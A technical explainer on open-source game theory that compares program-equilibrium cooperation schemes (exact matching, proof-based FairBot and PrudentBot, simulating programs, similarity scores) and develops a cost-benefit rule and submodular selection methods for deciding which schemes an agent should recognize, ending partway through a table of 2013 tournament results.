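# Choosing which cooperation schemes an agent should recognize when counterpart designs are uncertain

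## What does it mean for an agent to recognize a cooperation scheme?

Open-source game theory studies agents that can read one another's source code. Two charities might each publish the program that decides where their donations go, or two companies might show each other their negotiating software. Such an agent can make its behavior depend on the other side's code, and can cooperate in situations where agents that knew nothing of each other would not. Different researchers have devised several techniques for this, and some do not work together, so whoever builds an agent has to choose which to support.

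The *counterpart* is the other agent in an encounter, and an agent's *design* is its whole decision program. A *cooperation scheme* is a rule that programs use to decide, from each other's code, whether to cooperate. The *recognizer* is the part of an agent that tests whether a counterpart qualifies for cooperation. An agent recognizes a scheme when counterparts that rely on that scheme can pass the agent's test.

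### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

The standard test case is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 (R, the reward). If both defect, each gets 1 (P, the punishment). If only one defects, the defector gets 5 (T, the temptation) and the cooperator gets 0 (S, the sucker's payoff). These are the traditional values, and *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses them too. Each player gets more by defecting whatever the other does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). So both defect and get 1 each, although they would each have gotten 3 if both had cooperated.

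In a *program game*, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action directly. Each program receives the other's text as input, then cooperates or defects. A pair of programs forms a *program equilibrium* (a term from the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz) if neither player could gain by submitting a different program. Switching programs changes the counterpart's input and can therefore change its action, whereas switching to defection in the plain game leaves the other player's action unchanged.

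### Four routes to cooperation

In the oldest scheme, a program cooperates if its counterpart's source code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. R. Preston McAfee described it in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988 and Tennenholtz in 2004. A program can obtain its own source code by *quining*, a trick for writing code that reproduces itself. Two copies cooperate and earn 3 each. Anyone who submits a different program faces defection and earns at most 1, so nobody gains by switching.

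Trivial differences between programs are enough to break exact matching. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that a stray comment can cause a mismatch, and that a version written in C++ defects against one written in Python. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, gave another example in *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026). If one programmer writes "if the two programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another writes "if they are different, defect, else cooperate", the two programs defect against each other.

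In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) replace textual comparison with mathematical proof. Their program FairBot looks for a proof that its counterpart will cooperate with it, and cooperates exactly when such a proof exists. The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, which can describe programs by encoding them as numbers. As long as Peano Arithmetic proves only true things, FairBot never cooperates with a counterpart that defects against it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although they appear stuck because each needs evidence about the other. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen face this case without hints, himself included, got it wrong at first.

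The reason is Löb's theorem (1955). Let □p mean "p has a proof in Peano Arithmetic". The theorem is that if Peano Arithmetic proves □p → p, it also proves p. Let p be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its counterpart will cooperate, so □p → p follows from its code. By the theorem, p has a proof, so each FairBot finds it and both cooperate. The argument also works for two programs that follow the same rule but have different source code. Let A be "the first program cooperates with the second" and B be "the second program cooperates with the first". The code gives □A → B and □B → A, hence □(A and B) → (A and B), so by the theorem both programs cooperate.

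FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and so gets 3 when it could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. PrudentBot also requires a proof that the counterpart defects against DefectBot, which always defects. This proof needs a stronger system, PA+1, which is Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, including "DefectBot cooperates", and Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. It therefore cannot prove that a FairBot will find no proof that DefectBot cooperates.

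FairBot in this form can't be written as a program, because no procedure can decide in every case whether a proof exists. Critch's version searches all proofs of up to k characters and defects if none of them shows that its counterpart cooperates. He then proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and used it to show that any two programs he calls "G-fair" cooperate once their length limits are large enough. A program is G-fair if it cooperates whenever there is a proof that its counterpart cooperates, provided the proof fits within a length limit that grows with the counterpart's code.

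A more direct idea is to run the counterpart and copy what it does, but two programs that both do this call each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this by having the program cooperate outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the counterpart on the program's source code and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each level of simulation has probability ε of stopping, so the chain ends with probability one, after about 1/ε levels on average. The innermost call cooperates, and each level above copies it. Oesterheld calls this program ε-grounded FairBot, but this report calls it "the simulating program" to distinguish it from the proof-based FairBot.

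There is a ceiling on ε. A counterpart that always defects collects 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, which makes 1 + 4ε and exceeds 3 only when ε is above 1/2. Occasional defection is the greater threat. A counterpart that cooperates with probability p, tossing fresh coins in the simulated run and the real one, can expect

1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)p − (1 − ε)p²

and this is highest at full cooperation, p = 1, only while ε is at most 1/3. At ε = 0.4, for example, cooperating nine times in ten earns about 3.01. (Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, has a ceiling of 2/3, for a game in which the temptation is 4.) A realistic ε would be far smaller. At 0.01 an unconditional defector earns 1.04.

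Similarity scores require neither proofs nor simulations. Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein, Roger Grosse, Vincent Conitzer and Jakob Foerster introduced them in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022). Each program sees one number that measures how different the two programs are. The natural policy, written (C, θ, D), is to cooperate when the number is at most θ and defect when it is higher. Exact matching is the extreme case where θ = 0 and the score is zero only for identical texts. Under a technical condition on how the score treats very different programs, Oesterheld et al. prove that if either player in an equilibrium plays the action for scores above its threshold, the outcome is also an equilibrium of the game without scores. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that outcome is mutual defection, so programs can cooperate in equilibrium only when they count as similar.

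*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) treats similarity as the probability b that the counterpart makes the same switch as oneself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, switching from cooperation to outright defection then earns 1 with probability b and 5 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 5 − 4b. This is no better than the 3 from mutual cooperation once b reaches 1/2. If agents can also defect with some probability, each randomizing independently, the threshold rises to 2/3. Some games are less favorable than the Prisoner's Dilemma. The same paper constructs a symmetric two-player game with no stable outcome of this kind for any b strictly between 0 and 1.

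Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, varied how much information eight programs had about their counterparts, and measured how much of the uncertainty about a counterpart's identity that information removed. When programs required 80% confidence before cooperating, full cooperation became an equilibrium once the information removed 48% of the uncertainty if it grouped programs by behaviour, or 57% if it grouped them by code structure. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency. These figures depend on the payoffs, the choice of programs, and an assumed answer to an unsolved problem in logic that also affects PrudentBot.

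### Which schemes cooperate with which

A developer who supports one scheme automatically supports some of the others. Oesterheld compared every scheme except similarity and found that the proof-based and simulating programs cooperate with one another, but exact matching cooperates with none of them. The table below shows his results and the entries that remain unsettled. "Yes" means that both programs cooperate. The lower half is left out because it would repeat the upper.

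| | Exact matching | FairBot (proof) | PrudentBot (proof) | Simulating program | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact matching** | Yes, if the texts are identical | No | No | No | No |
| **FairBot (proof)** | | Yes | Yes with unlimited proofs; **unsettled** with limited ones | Yes | **Unsettled** |
| **PrudentBot (proof)** | | | Yes with unlimited proofs; **unsettled** with limited ones | Only if PrudentBot tolerates a little cooperation with DefectBot | **Unsettled** |
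| **Simulating program** | | | | Yes | **Unsettled** |
| **Similarity score** | | | | | Yes, if the score is within both thresholds |

The simulating program cooperates with any counterpart, even DefectBot, with probability ε. The original PrudentBot therefore can't prove that the program always defects against DefectBot, so it defects against the program. Oesterheld's modified version requires only a proof that the counterpart defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ, and the two programs then cooperate as long as θ is no more than 1 − ε. A difference of one percentage point in θ or ε can decide whether they earn 3 each or about 1 each, and developers who don't communicate have no particular reason to choose compatible values.

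When proofs are limited to k characters, nobody knows whether PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot or even with a copy of itself. To cooperate with FairBot, PrudentBot must prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because it finds no proof that DefectBot will cooperate, but proving that no such proof exists within k characters may itself take more than k characters. Duclaux and colleagues show that a program cannot always prove that a search failed while staying within that search's own length limit. Both pairs cooperate if the proof fits within the limit in this case, and defect otherwise. Showing that it fits would answer an open question about how long a proof a formal system needs to show that it contains no short contradiction. PrudentBot doesn't face this problem with a counterpart that uses simulation, because a short calculation shows how that counterpart acts towards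 DefectBot, and no failed search is involved.

The similarity column is mostly open because the similarity literature studies programs that receive only the similarity score. Some entries are easy to guess. A simulating program copies whatever the similarity program does to it, so the outcome would depend on whether the score rates a simulator as close, which will vary from score to score. An exact matcher defects in any case, so a similarity program lenient enough to rate it as close would cooperate and get 0.

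### FairBot against the simulating program

The table's most informative entry pairs a proof-based program with a simulating one, because the two work in entirely different ways. In Oesterheld's argument, which follows, F is FairBot, G is the simulating program, and p is the sentence "G cooperates with F".

1. If p has a proof, F finds it and cooperates with G. This is simply F's definition.
2. If F cooperates with G, then G cooperates with F however the coin falls. Either G cooperates outright, or it runs F and copies F's cooperation.
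3. Put together, these give □p → p. Both come straight from the source code, so Peano Arithmetic can prove the implication.
4. By Löb's theorem p has a proof. F finds it and cooperates, G cooperates too, and each earns 3.

A close relative of FairBot does not need Löb's theorem here. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my counterpart cooperates", which is step 2 when the counterpart is G.

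The argument assumes that the proof system can reason about chance. Oesterheld arranges this by giving G an infinite string of random bits and having it cooperate outright when the first n are all zero, so that ε = 1/2ⁿ and a proof only has to deal with two cases. He also ignores limits on proof length. The same four steps work with Critch's bounded theorem in place of Löb's, but only when F's limit k is large enough, and the theorem guarantees that a threshold exists without giving its value. Below the threshold, F finds no proof and defects. With ε at 0.01, F then earns 1.04 and G earns 0.99.

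The bounded theorem in turn requires a proof system that can verify its own proofs with a reasonable amount of work. Critch and colleagues assumed that this work is proportional to the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues did not need that assumption. For one concrete system, they proved a much looser bound, a polynomial of degree 16, and showed that it is enough for the theorem. They had a computer check the whole argument.

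Running time matters more for G than for F, because F only reads G's text, while G has to run F. If F's search tries strings in alphabetical order, it takes time exponential in the length of the proofs. Suppose G's developer adds a time limit and has G defect when it expires. If F's search takes longer than that limit, G will defect in nearly every encounter. Then p is false, so no sound system can prove it, and F defects as well, even if its own time limit is generous.

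### Can a program judge by behaviour alone?

Barasz and colleagues considered fixing exact matching by giving the program a list of source codes to accept. They rejected this as brittle and opaque, since all the reasoning about who deserves cooperation would happen outside the program. Their complaint suggests an objection to choosing schemes at all. If a program can work out how a counterpart will behave, it can cooperate with any that cooperates back, so it needs no list of codes or schemes.

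FairBot and PrudentBot belong to a class that Barasz and colleagues call *modal agents*, whose actions depend only on what is provable about the counterpart's actions. They prove that a modal agent treats any two counterparts alike if those counterparts provably act alike. Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or search for proofs in formal systems that contradict each other. Simulation also gives the same treatment to programs that act the same, according to the abstract of *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. FairBot cooperates with the simulating program even if FairBot's developer has never heard of simulation. For a developer who expects to meet only programs of these kinds, one well-made behavioural test can replace several entries on a list of recognized schemes.

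Judging by behaviour does not help with counterparts that look at text. A behavioural test correctly predicts that an exact matcher will defect, and an agent can change that result only by being the program the matcher is looking for. Filan raised a related difficulty with Oesterheld. Two exact matchers that differ only in wording follow the same logic but cooperate with different texts, so judging by behaviour does not even classify them as the same kind of program.

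Two programs that both judge counterparts by their behaviour can also fail to cooperate. Critch and colleagues describe a program that reverses FairBot's default: it cooperates unless it can prove that the counterpart will defect. Two copies of it with a large enough proof limit defect against each other despite this default, because by the bounded form of Löb's theorem the prediction of defection fulfils itself. Critch and colleagues left open what happens when this program meets FairBot, and Duclaux and colleagues have since settled the question for their proof system. At every proof limit, FairBot defects and receives 5, while the other program cooperates and receives 0. Both programs judge only by provable behaviour, but FairBot looks for a proof of cooperation and the other looks for a proof of defection, so someone still has to choose which test an agent should use.

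FairBot cooperates only with counterparts whose cooperation it can verify within its limit, so it defects against a cooperative program whose code is too tangled to analyse, as Critch and colleagues note. A large neural network may be an extreme case, and Oesterheld, in conversation with Filan, wondered which programs one can prove things about in practice. Stronger proof systems help, but no fixed strength is enough. Barasz and colleagues give a family of slow-moving variants of FairBot, indexed by K, and state that for any modal agent that defects against DefectBot, there is some K beyond which it reaches mutual cooperation with none of them.

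Simulation can handle only one recursive call at a time, which is enough for two players. With three, each program would have to run two others, and Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer calculate in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that every simulation would start 2 − 2ε new ones on average. At ε = 0.01 that is 1.98, so the number of simulations would nearly double at each step. Testing the counterpart on sample inputs takes less computation but loses the guarantee. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes, the stable outcomes (leaving aside random choice among programs) are those of the plain game, which here means mutual defection. A test on a fixed set of inputs allows such unobserved changes on every other input, so a *mimic*, a program built to pass a recognizer's test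 and then defect, can exploit it.

Even with unlimited proofs, no single way of judging counterparts by their behaviour would be best. Barasz and colleagues show that for any two modal agents that do not act identically towards all other modal agents, some third modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other. They doubt that anyone would ordinarily encounter such spiteful programs, but this is a judgement about which counterparts are likely, which theorems about the programs themselves cannot establish.

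In practice, lists of recognized schemes tend to come back as shortcuts. Critch and colleagues respond to the objection that proof search is slow by noting that the search order doesn't affect the theorem, so a program could try the known proof of mutual cooperation first and finish in a fraction of a second. Oesterheld suggested a similar shortcut for simulation to Filan, in which a program checks whether its counterpart also simulates and, if so, works out directly where the long chain of calls would end instead of running it. Each shortcut tests for one particular scheme and speeds up only the encounters its developer anticipated.

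## When is it worth recognizing one more scheme?

Recognizing another scheme can bring an agent new partners, but it always has some drawback, if only the time needed to run another test. Suppose an agent already recognizes some schemes and defects against any counterpart that passes none of its tests. Its developer can estimate the agent's average payoff per encounter with and without one more scheme, and add the scheme if it raises the average.

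### The marginal rule

Five quantities describe the new scheme. Its *marginal coverage* u is the share of counterparts with which cooperation becomes possible only when the developer adds it. The false rejection rate b is the fraction of those counterparts that the new test wrongly turns away. The share of all encounters in which the new test admits a defector that the agent used to defect against is m. The inspection cost c is what the test costs per encounter, and a is the expected loss per encounter from added attack surface (the new code and inputs through which a hostile counterpart could make the agent fail). The scheme is worth adding when

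u(1 − b)(R − P) > m(P − S) + c + a

The payoff terms come from comparing the same encounter before and after the addition:

| Counterpart | Share of encounters | Payoff before | Payoff after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates if accepted, and passes the new test | u(1 − b) | P = 1 | R = 3 | +2 |
| Cooperates if accepted, but fails the new test | ub | P = 1 | P = 1 | 0 |
| Defects, but passes the new test | m | P = 1 | S = 0 | −1 |

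A false rejection leaves both sides defecting, as before, so b reduces the gain but adds no loss. The signs are the same in every Prisoner's Dilemma because R > P > S.

Both c and a have to be in the same units as the payoffs and averaged over all encounters. If running a test lowers the agent's payoff by 0.1 and the agent needs it in half of its encounters, because earlier tests settle the rest, the test adds 0.05 to c. The cost of writing the test, divided by the number of encounters the developer expects, is also part of c. If an attacker exploits a flaw in the new code in one encounter in a thousand and each attack lowers the agent's payoff by 20, a is 0.02. The developer has to calculate u from a prior over designs, which is the probability they assign to each design the agent may meet.

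For some schemes, m is zero by construction. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that neither FairBot nor an exact matcher ever cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. The simulating program, however, cooperates with a defector with probability ε. If ε is 0.01 and a fifth of encounters are with defectors, m is 0.002.

If c and a are negligible, the rule reduces to m < 2u(1 − b). The scheme is then worth recognizing as long as it admits fewer than two mimics for every genuine cooperator, so more than a third of the counterparts it admits must be genuine. That fraction depends on the payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Critch uses (R = 2, P = 1, S = 0), an agent loses as much from being exploited as it gains from mutual cooperation, so more than half must be genuine.

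Medicine has a similar formula. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on breast irradiation, uses Peirce's measure of the value of a diagnostic test, which is the profit from each true positive times the number of true positives, minus the loss from each false positive times the number of false positives, all divided by the number of cases. For recognizing a scheme, the profit is R − P and the loss is P − S. According to the paper, nobody can measure the profit and the loss in most applications. A game theorist stipulates them, but the developer of an agent that negotiates real contracts has much the same difficulty measuring them as doctors do.

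The rule leaves out programs that cooperate unconditionally. An agent earns T = 5 by defecting against such a program, but only R = 3 if the new test leads it to cooperate. A full account would therefore subtract w(T − R), where w is the share of encounters in which the test admits an unconditional cooperator. PrudentBot is designed to keep w at zero. Barasz and colleagues argue that unconditional cooperators are less unusual than they sound, because many things that nobody would think of as players fit the description. Their admittedly facetious example is a cold virus that "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, though nobody cooperates in return by infecting their friends. For an agent that meets only programs written by competent developers, w is probably small, and the calculations below set it to zero.

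Sometimes no scheme is worth recognizing. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament for programs that could read each other's source, program analysis was so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. There, u(1 − b) was too low to outweigh the other terms. The successor tournament gave every entrant a sandboxed way to simulate opponents, which lowers both c and a because entrants no longer have to build and secure their own simulator. One contest among hobbyists' programs is weak evidence about today's agents, but an agent can always choose to recognize no scheme, which has a value of zero in this model.

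### Three schemes without overlap

Suppose a developer is considering three schemes, A, B and C, that admit entirely different counterparts. Suppose also that none of the tests makes false rejections (b = 0). The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Scheme | u | m | c + a | Net value | Net value with payoffs × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 5.99 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 3.45 |
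| C | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.25 |

For scheme B the calculation is 0.20 × 2 − 0.05 × 1 − 0.05 = 0.30. For scheme C it is 0.04 × 2 − 0.05 × 1 − 0.05 = −0.02, so the developer drops C and supports A and B, for a total of 0.89 per encounter.

The decisions about A and B are more secure than the decision about C. Scheme A would still be worth recognizing if its true coverage were 1% instead of 30%. B breaks even at 5%, so it would still be worth recognizing if its estimated coverage were almost four times too high. C also breaks even at 5%, but its estimated coverage is 4%, so an error of a little over one percentage point would reverse the decision. Anyone's estimate of the population of designs is unlikely to be that precise. The decision about C also matters least, because recognizing a scheme this close to breaking even gains or loses very little.

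### When the stakes rise

The last column of the table multiplies all the payoffs by ten and leaves c + a unchanged. C's net value is then 0.04 × 20 − 0.05 × 10 − 0.05 = 0.25, so the developer should add it. If the payoffs are multiplied by k, C's net value is 0.03k − 0.05, which is positive when k exceeds 5/3. Running a test costs the same whether the contract is for ten dollars or ten thousand, so more schemes are worth supporting when more is at stake.

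This works only if, before fixed costs, the scheme gains more from cooperators than it loses to mimics, that is, if u(1 − b)(R − P) exceeds m(P − S). With Critch's payoffs, C gains 0.04 from cooperators and loses 0.05 to mimics. After fixed costs, it is worth −0.06 at the original stakes, −0.15 at ten times the stakes, and even less at higher stakes.

The reversal also assumes that m stays at 0.05, but higher stakes give attackers more reason to raise it. A mimic that gets through earns T instead of P, a gain of 4 at the original stakes and 40 at ten times the stakes, so programs that were not worth writing before may be worth writing now. C breaks even when m equals 0.08 − 0.05/k. This threshold is 0.03 at the original stakes and 0.075 at ten times the stakes, and it stays below 0.08 however large k becomes. If the tenfold increase in stakes raises the share of mimics from 5% of encounters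 to more than 7.5%, the developer is still better off leaving C out.

Attackers can also undo the reversal through a. The calculation held a fixed, but a flaw that lets an attacker take everything at stake causes ten times the loss when the stakes are ten times as high. If a grows in proportion to the stakes and c stays fixed, C is worth 0.25 − 9a at ten times the stakes, where a is measured at the original stakes. C is then a bad choice at both levels if more than about 0.028 of the 0.05 comes from attack surface.

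If a theorem guarantees that a scheme's *m* is zero, as with a sound proof search, mimics cannot respond. Higher stakes then favour recognizing the scheme, unless *a* grows fast enough to cancel the gain.

### Schemes that overlap

Adding up net values worked in the example because no counterpart passed more than one test, but real schemes can overlap. Oesterheld found that proof-based and simulating programs cooperate with each other, so a developer whose agent already searches for proofs may gain nothing by adding simulation.

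Suppose that 30% of counterparts are FairBots, 20% are simulating programs, and a proof test and a simulation test would each admit all of them. Each test alone has u = 0.50 and, with costs of 0.05, a net value of 0.95. Adding these values gives 1.90, but the pair is worth only 0.90, because the second test admits no additional counterparts and still costs 0.05. In practice the overlap would be incomplete, because some programs are too tangled for any short proof but quick to run, and others are easy to reason about but slow. If 6% of counterparts are tangled but quick, simulation has a marginal coverage of 0.06 for an agent that already uses proofs. The rule should use this figure rather than the 0.50 that simulation would achieve alone.

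This makes the choice a version of *maximum coverage*, the standard problem of picking K sets from an overlapping collection so that together they contain as much as possible. Here each set contains the counterparts that one scheme admits, weighted by how likely the agent is to meet them. Adding a scheme never reduces coverage, and a scheme adds at least as much to a small selection as to any larger selection that includes the small one. This second property, diminishing returns, makes coverage a *submodular* function.

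Choosing schemes greedily, by taking the one with the largest coverage and then repeatedly adding whichever increases coverage most, can miss the best combination. Suppose four groups of counterparts each make up 20% of encounters. Scheme X admits groups 1 and 2, scheme Y admits groups 3 and 4, and scheme Z admits groups 1 and 3 plus a further 1% of encounters. With room for two schemes, the greedy method picks Z first because it covers 41%, while X and Y cover 40% each. Adding either X or Y then brings the total to 61%, whereas X and Y together would have covered 80%.

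When choosing K schemes, the greedy choice achieves at least 1 − [(K − 1)/K]ᴷ of the best possible coverage. That is 75% for two schemes, about 70% for three, and never less than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The guarantee goes back to *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions—I* (Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher, 1978). *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions II* (Fisher, Nemhauser and Wolsey, 1978) states it in this form. At any step, adding all K schemes in the best set would close the gap between the current coverage and the best possible coverage. Because returns diminish, at least one of those schemes would close at least 1/K of the gap by itself, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After K steps, at most [(K − 1)/K]ᴷ of the original gap remains.

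The guarantee improves as the schemes overlap less. The usual measure of overlap is *curvature*, which here means the largest fraction of its stand-alone coverage that any scheme loses when the agent already supports all the others. *Curvature Beyond Positivity* (Chen and Kuhnle, 2026) gives the classical bound as (1 − e⁻ᶜ)/c, where c is now the curvature. This approaches 100% as the overlap disappears, is about 79% at a curvature of one half, and falls to 63% at a curvature of 1, when some scheme adds nothing to the rest. *New performance guarantees for the greedy maximization of submodular set functions* (Laitila and Moilanen, 2015) improves the bound for a developer who will support at least half of the available schemes.

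### Why costs can void the guarantee

The argument above considers only coverage, but the developer cares about coverage minus costs. Harshaw, Feldman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Submodular Maximization Beyond Non-negativity* that subtracting a fixed cost for each item, here a scheme, preserves diminishing returns. But a larger selection can then be worth less than a smaller one, and some selections can have negative value. The argument requires that neither happen.

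The greedy method is known to fail when schemes carry penalties, and a small example shows how. Suppose that ten narrow schemes each admit a different 5% of counterparts, which is worth 0.10, and each carries a penalty of 0.01. Each scheme then has a net value of 0.09, and all ten together have 0.90. A broad scheme admits the same 50% but carries a penalty of 0.85, perhaps because it runs untrusted code, so its net value is 0.15. The greedy method picks the broad scheme first because 0.15 is more than 0.09. Each narrow scheme would then add a penalty but no coverage, so the method stops with a sixth of the available value. With more and narrower schemes, that fraction can be made arbitrarily close to zero. The problem is not limited to the greedy method. *Efficient and Provable Multi-Query Optimization* (2015) contains a hardness result that rules out guaranteeing any constant fraction of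 the best value for submodular functions that can be negative, even when choosing nothing has value zero.

Harshaw and colleagues fix the method by discounting benefits most at the first step and counting them in full only at the last. With room for K schemes, step i (counting from zero) multiplies each scheme's added benefit by (1 − 1/K)^(K − i − 1), subtracts the scheme's cost, and accepts the best scheme only if the result is positive. In the example, K is 10 and the first multiplier is about 0.39. The broad scheme scores 0.39 − 0.85, which is negative, while a narrow one scores 0.039 − 0.01. The method then chooses all ten narrow schemes. In general, it guarantees a net benefit of at least 63% of the best selection's benefit minus that selection's full cost, which is 0.53 here. Chen and Kuhnle note that this guarantee is uninformative once costs reach about 63% of benefits.

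Chen and Kuhnle's own remedy keeps ordinary greedy selection but removes any earlier choice that later additions have made worthless. They prove a guarantee that holds even when values are negative, using a version of curvature that can exceed 1. But in the example the curvature is about 6.7, so the guaranteed fraction is only 15%, and the method still ends up with the broad scheme and 17%.

Both results assume that returns diminish, and losses to mimics can break that assumption. Suppose that two schemes each admit a different 4% of cooperators but the same mimics, who make up 10% of encounters, and that each scheme has an overhead of 0.01. Either one alone is worth 0.08 − 0.10 − 0.01 = −0.03. Together they are worth 0.16 − 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.04, because a mimic that already passes one test does no more harm by passing the other. A developer who applies the marginal rule one scheme at a time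 will reject both, even though the pair is worth having. Shared machinery has the same effect. FairBot and PrudentBot both need a proof searcher, and the searcher's overhead counts against whichever is added first.

With only a few schemes, it is sensible to evaluate every combination rather than use a greedy method. The five schemes compared earlier have only 32 subsets. Greedy selection becomes useful when the options are variants, such as different proof limits, values of ε or program versions, because even thirty variants have more than a billion subsets.

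### Losing other agents' recognition

So far the calculation has assumed that existing partners stay when the agent gains a new test. But the test is part of the agent's source code, which its counterparts read. Cooperation takes two acceptances, and a change that helps the agent accept others can make others stop accepting the agent. If ℓ is the share of encounters in which an existing partner is lost, the rule becomes

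(u(1 − b) − ℓ)(R − P) > m(P − S) + c + a

as long as the agent notices the change and defects too. If it goes on cooperating with a partner that now defects, it loses R − S = 3 in that encounter instead of R − P = 2.

Exact matching is the extreme case. Suppose that scheme A in the three-scheme example is exact matching, so that 30% of counterparts are copies of the agent. Adding scheme B changes the agent's text, so every old copy now defects against it. B was clearly worth adding under the simple rule, but here it lowers the developer's payoff per encounter from 0.59 with A alone to 0.29. The developer gains 0.30 from B and loses 0.60 from the copies.

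Adding the old text to a list of accepted programs would lower the agent's average from 0.29 to −0.01, because the agent would score 0 instead of 1 against each old copy. Barasz and colleagues warn that anyone who extends exact matching with a list should include only programs that "would cooperate back with this variant", and the old copies would not.

The loss disappears if all the copies change at once, which one company can arrange if it runs them all. During a gradual update, versions with B earn more than versions without it once more than a quarter of the copies have switched. Below that point, each updated agent does worse than it would have unchanged. Copies run by other developers will update only if those developers choose to.

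Counterparts that judge by behaviour can also stop accepting an agent when it adds a scheme. Suppose an agent that searches for proofs adds the simulating scheme for counterparts about which it can prove nothing. The original PrudentBot accepted the agent before this change (at least with unlimited proofs) but rejects it afterwards, because the agent might now cooperate with DefectBot. If 10% of counterparts are PrudentBots of this kind and simulation gains the cooperation of a new 6%, the agent loses 0.20 and gains 0.12, before counting any other losses. Oesterheld's tolerant PrudentBot would still accept the agent if ε were small enough, but cutting ε to a tenth makes chains of simulations about ten times as long.

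Adding a scheme is less likely to disrupt cooperation with proof-based counterparts that don't share PrudentBot's extra requirement, a proof that the agent defects against DefectBot. An agent that adds new tests remains G-fair in Critch's sense as long as those tests always finish, because a proof that the counterpart will cooperate is still enough to make the agent cooperate. The counterpart doesn't need to work out whether the other tests succeed, because the agent cooperates either way. PrudentBot, however, must prove that every one of the agent's tests fails on DefectBot, so each new scheme adds another failure to prove.

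An agent's length matters even to forgiving counterparts. In the proof system of Duclaux and colleagues, a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, and a sentence about an agent must contain some name for the agent's program. Enough added code will therefore prevent any counterpart with a fixed proof limit from proving anything about the agent. Critch's growing limits avoid this but require more computation from the counterpart. Each added test also brings a simulating counterpart closer to its time limit.

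Adding an exception is worse than adding a scheme. Duclaux and colleagues consider a program that cooperates with everyone except one named program, which it tries to identify by proof search. Without the exception it would be CooperateBot, and FairBot would cooperate with it. With the exception, it still cooperates with FairBot, but only because its search finds no proof that FairBot is the named program. Whether FairBot can prove within its own limit that this search fails depends on the same open question that affects PrudentBot. If it can't, FairBot defects and the program gets 0 instead of the 3 CooperateBot would have gotten. Directly comparing the opponent's source code with the named program's would probably avoid the problem, since a short calculation shows that two given texts differ. A developer who wants to refuse one known attacker should therefore consider how to write the refusal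 as well as whom it covers.

Developers can't count on foreseeing such effects by reading the code, because specialists have gotten much smaller cases wrong. Critch and colleagues describe a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my counterpart defects", and state that it cooperates with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough proof limit, it defects against every program. If it defects, "I cooperate" is false and the whole conditional is true, so by Löb's theorem the proof it searches for exists whatever the counterpart does. Duclaux and colleagues also examined all 78 pairings among twelve short programs (counting each program against itself) and settled 69. The other nine depend on open questions about proof length. A developer who changes an agent should recheck it against each important type of counterpart, and should expect some outcomes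 to remain unknown.

An agent can limit the damage by making the new rule inactive unless both sides have it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes "renegotiation programs", which combine a default program with a rule that maps the default outcome to one that is better for at least one player and worse for neither. If both players' rules select the same improvement, both programs carry it out. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, two agents whose defaults lead to mutual defection could both have a rule that replaces it with mutual cooperation. Against any other counterpart, the program does what its default would have done. Counterparts that judge an agent by its behaviour therefore have no reason to stop cooperating with it when it adds the rule, although they may need longer proofs to see that nothing has changed. Exact matchers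 will still reject the agent because its text is different.

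## Where can a prior over counterpart designs come from, and what if it is wrong?

The marginal rule depends on how common each design is, which a developer can't observe directly. The developer can estimate it from programs that people wrote for tournaments, programs that language models wrote in experiments, other developers' descriptions of their agents, and the agent's own past encounters.

### Programs written for tournaments

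Members of the web forum LessWrong ran the 2013 tournament in which the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. Each entrant submitted one function in the programming language Scheme. Every program played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against each of the others and had ten seconds to choose. The highest total score won half a bitcoin. *Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results* lists 21 entries, and the top three all chose at random.

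Random choice worked partly because many other programs ran their opponent to see what it would do. A random program could cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the real match. Luck also played a part. Three programs that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28, although they behaved identically. One reader reran the tournament 100 times and got a different order:

| Entrant | What the program did | Original score | Mean of 100 reruns |
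|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperated with CooperateBots; otherwise waited nine seconds and defected | 33 | 37.1 |
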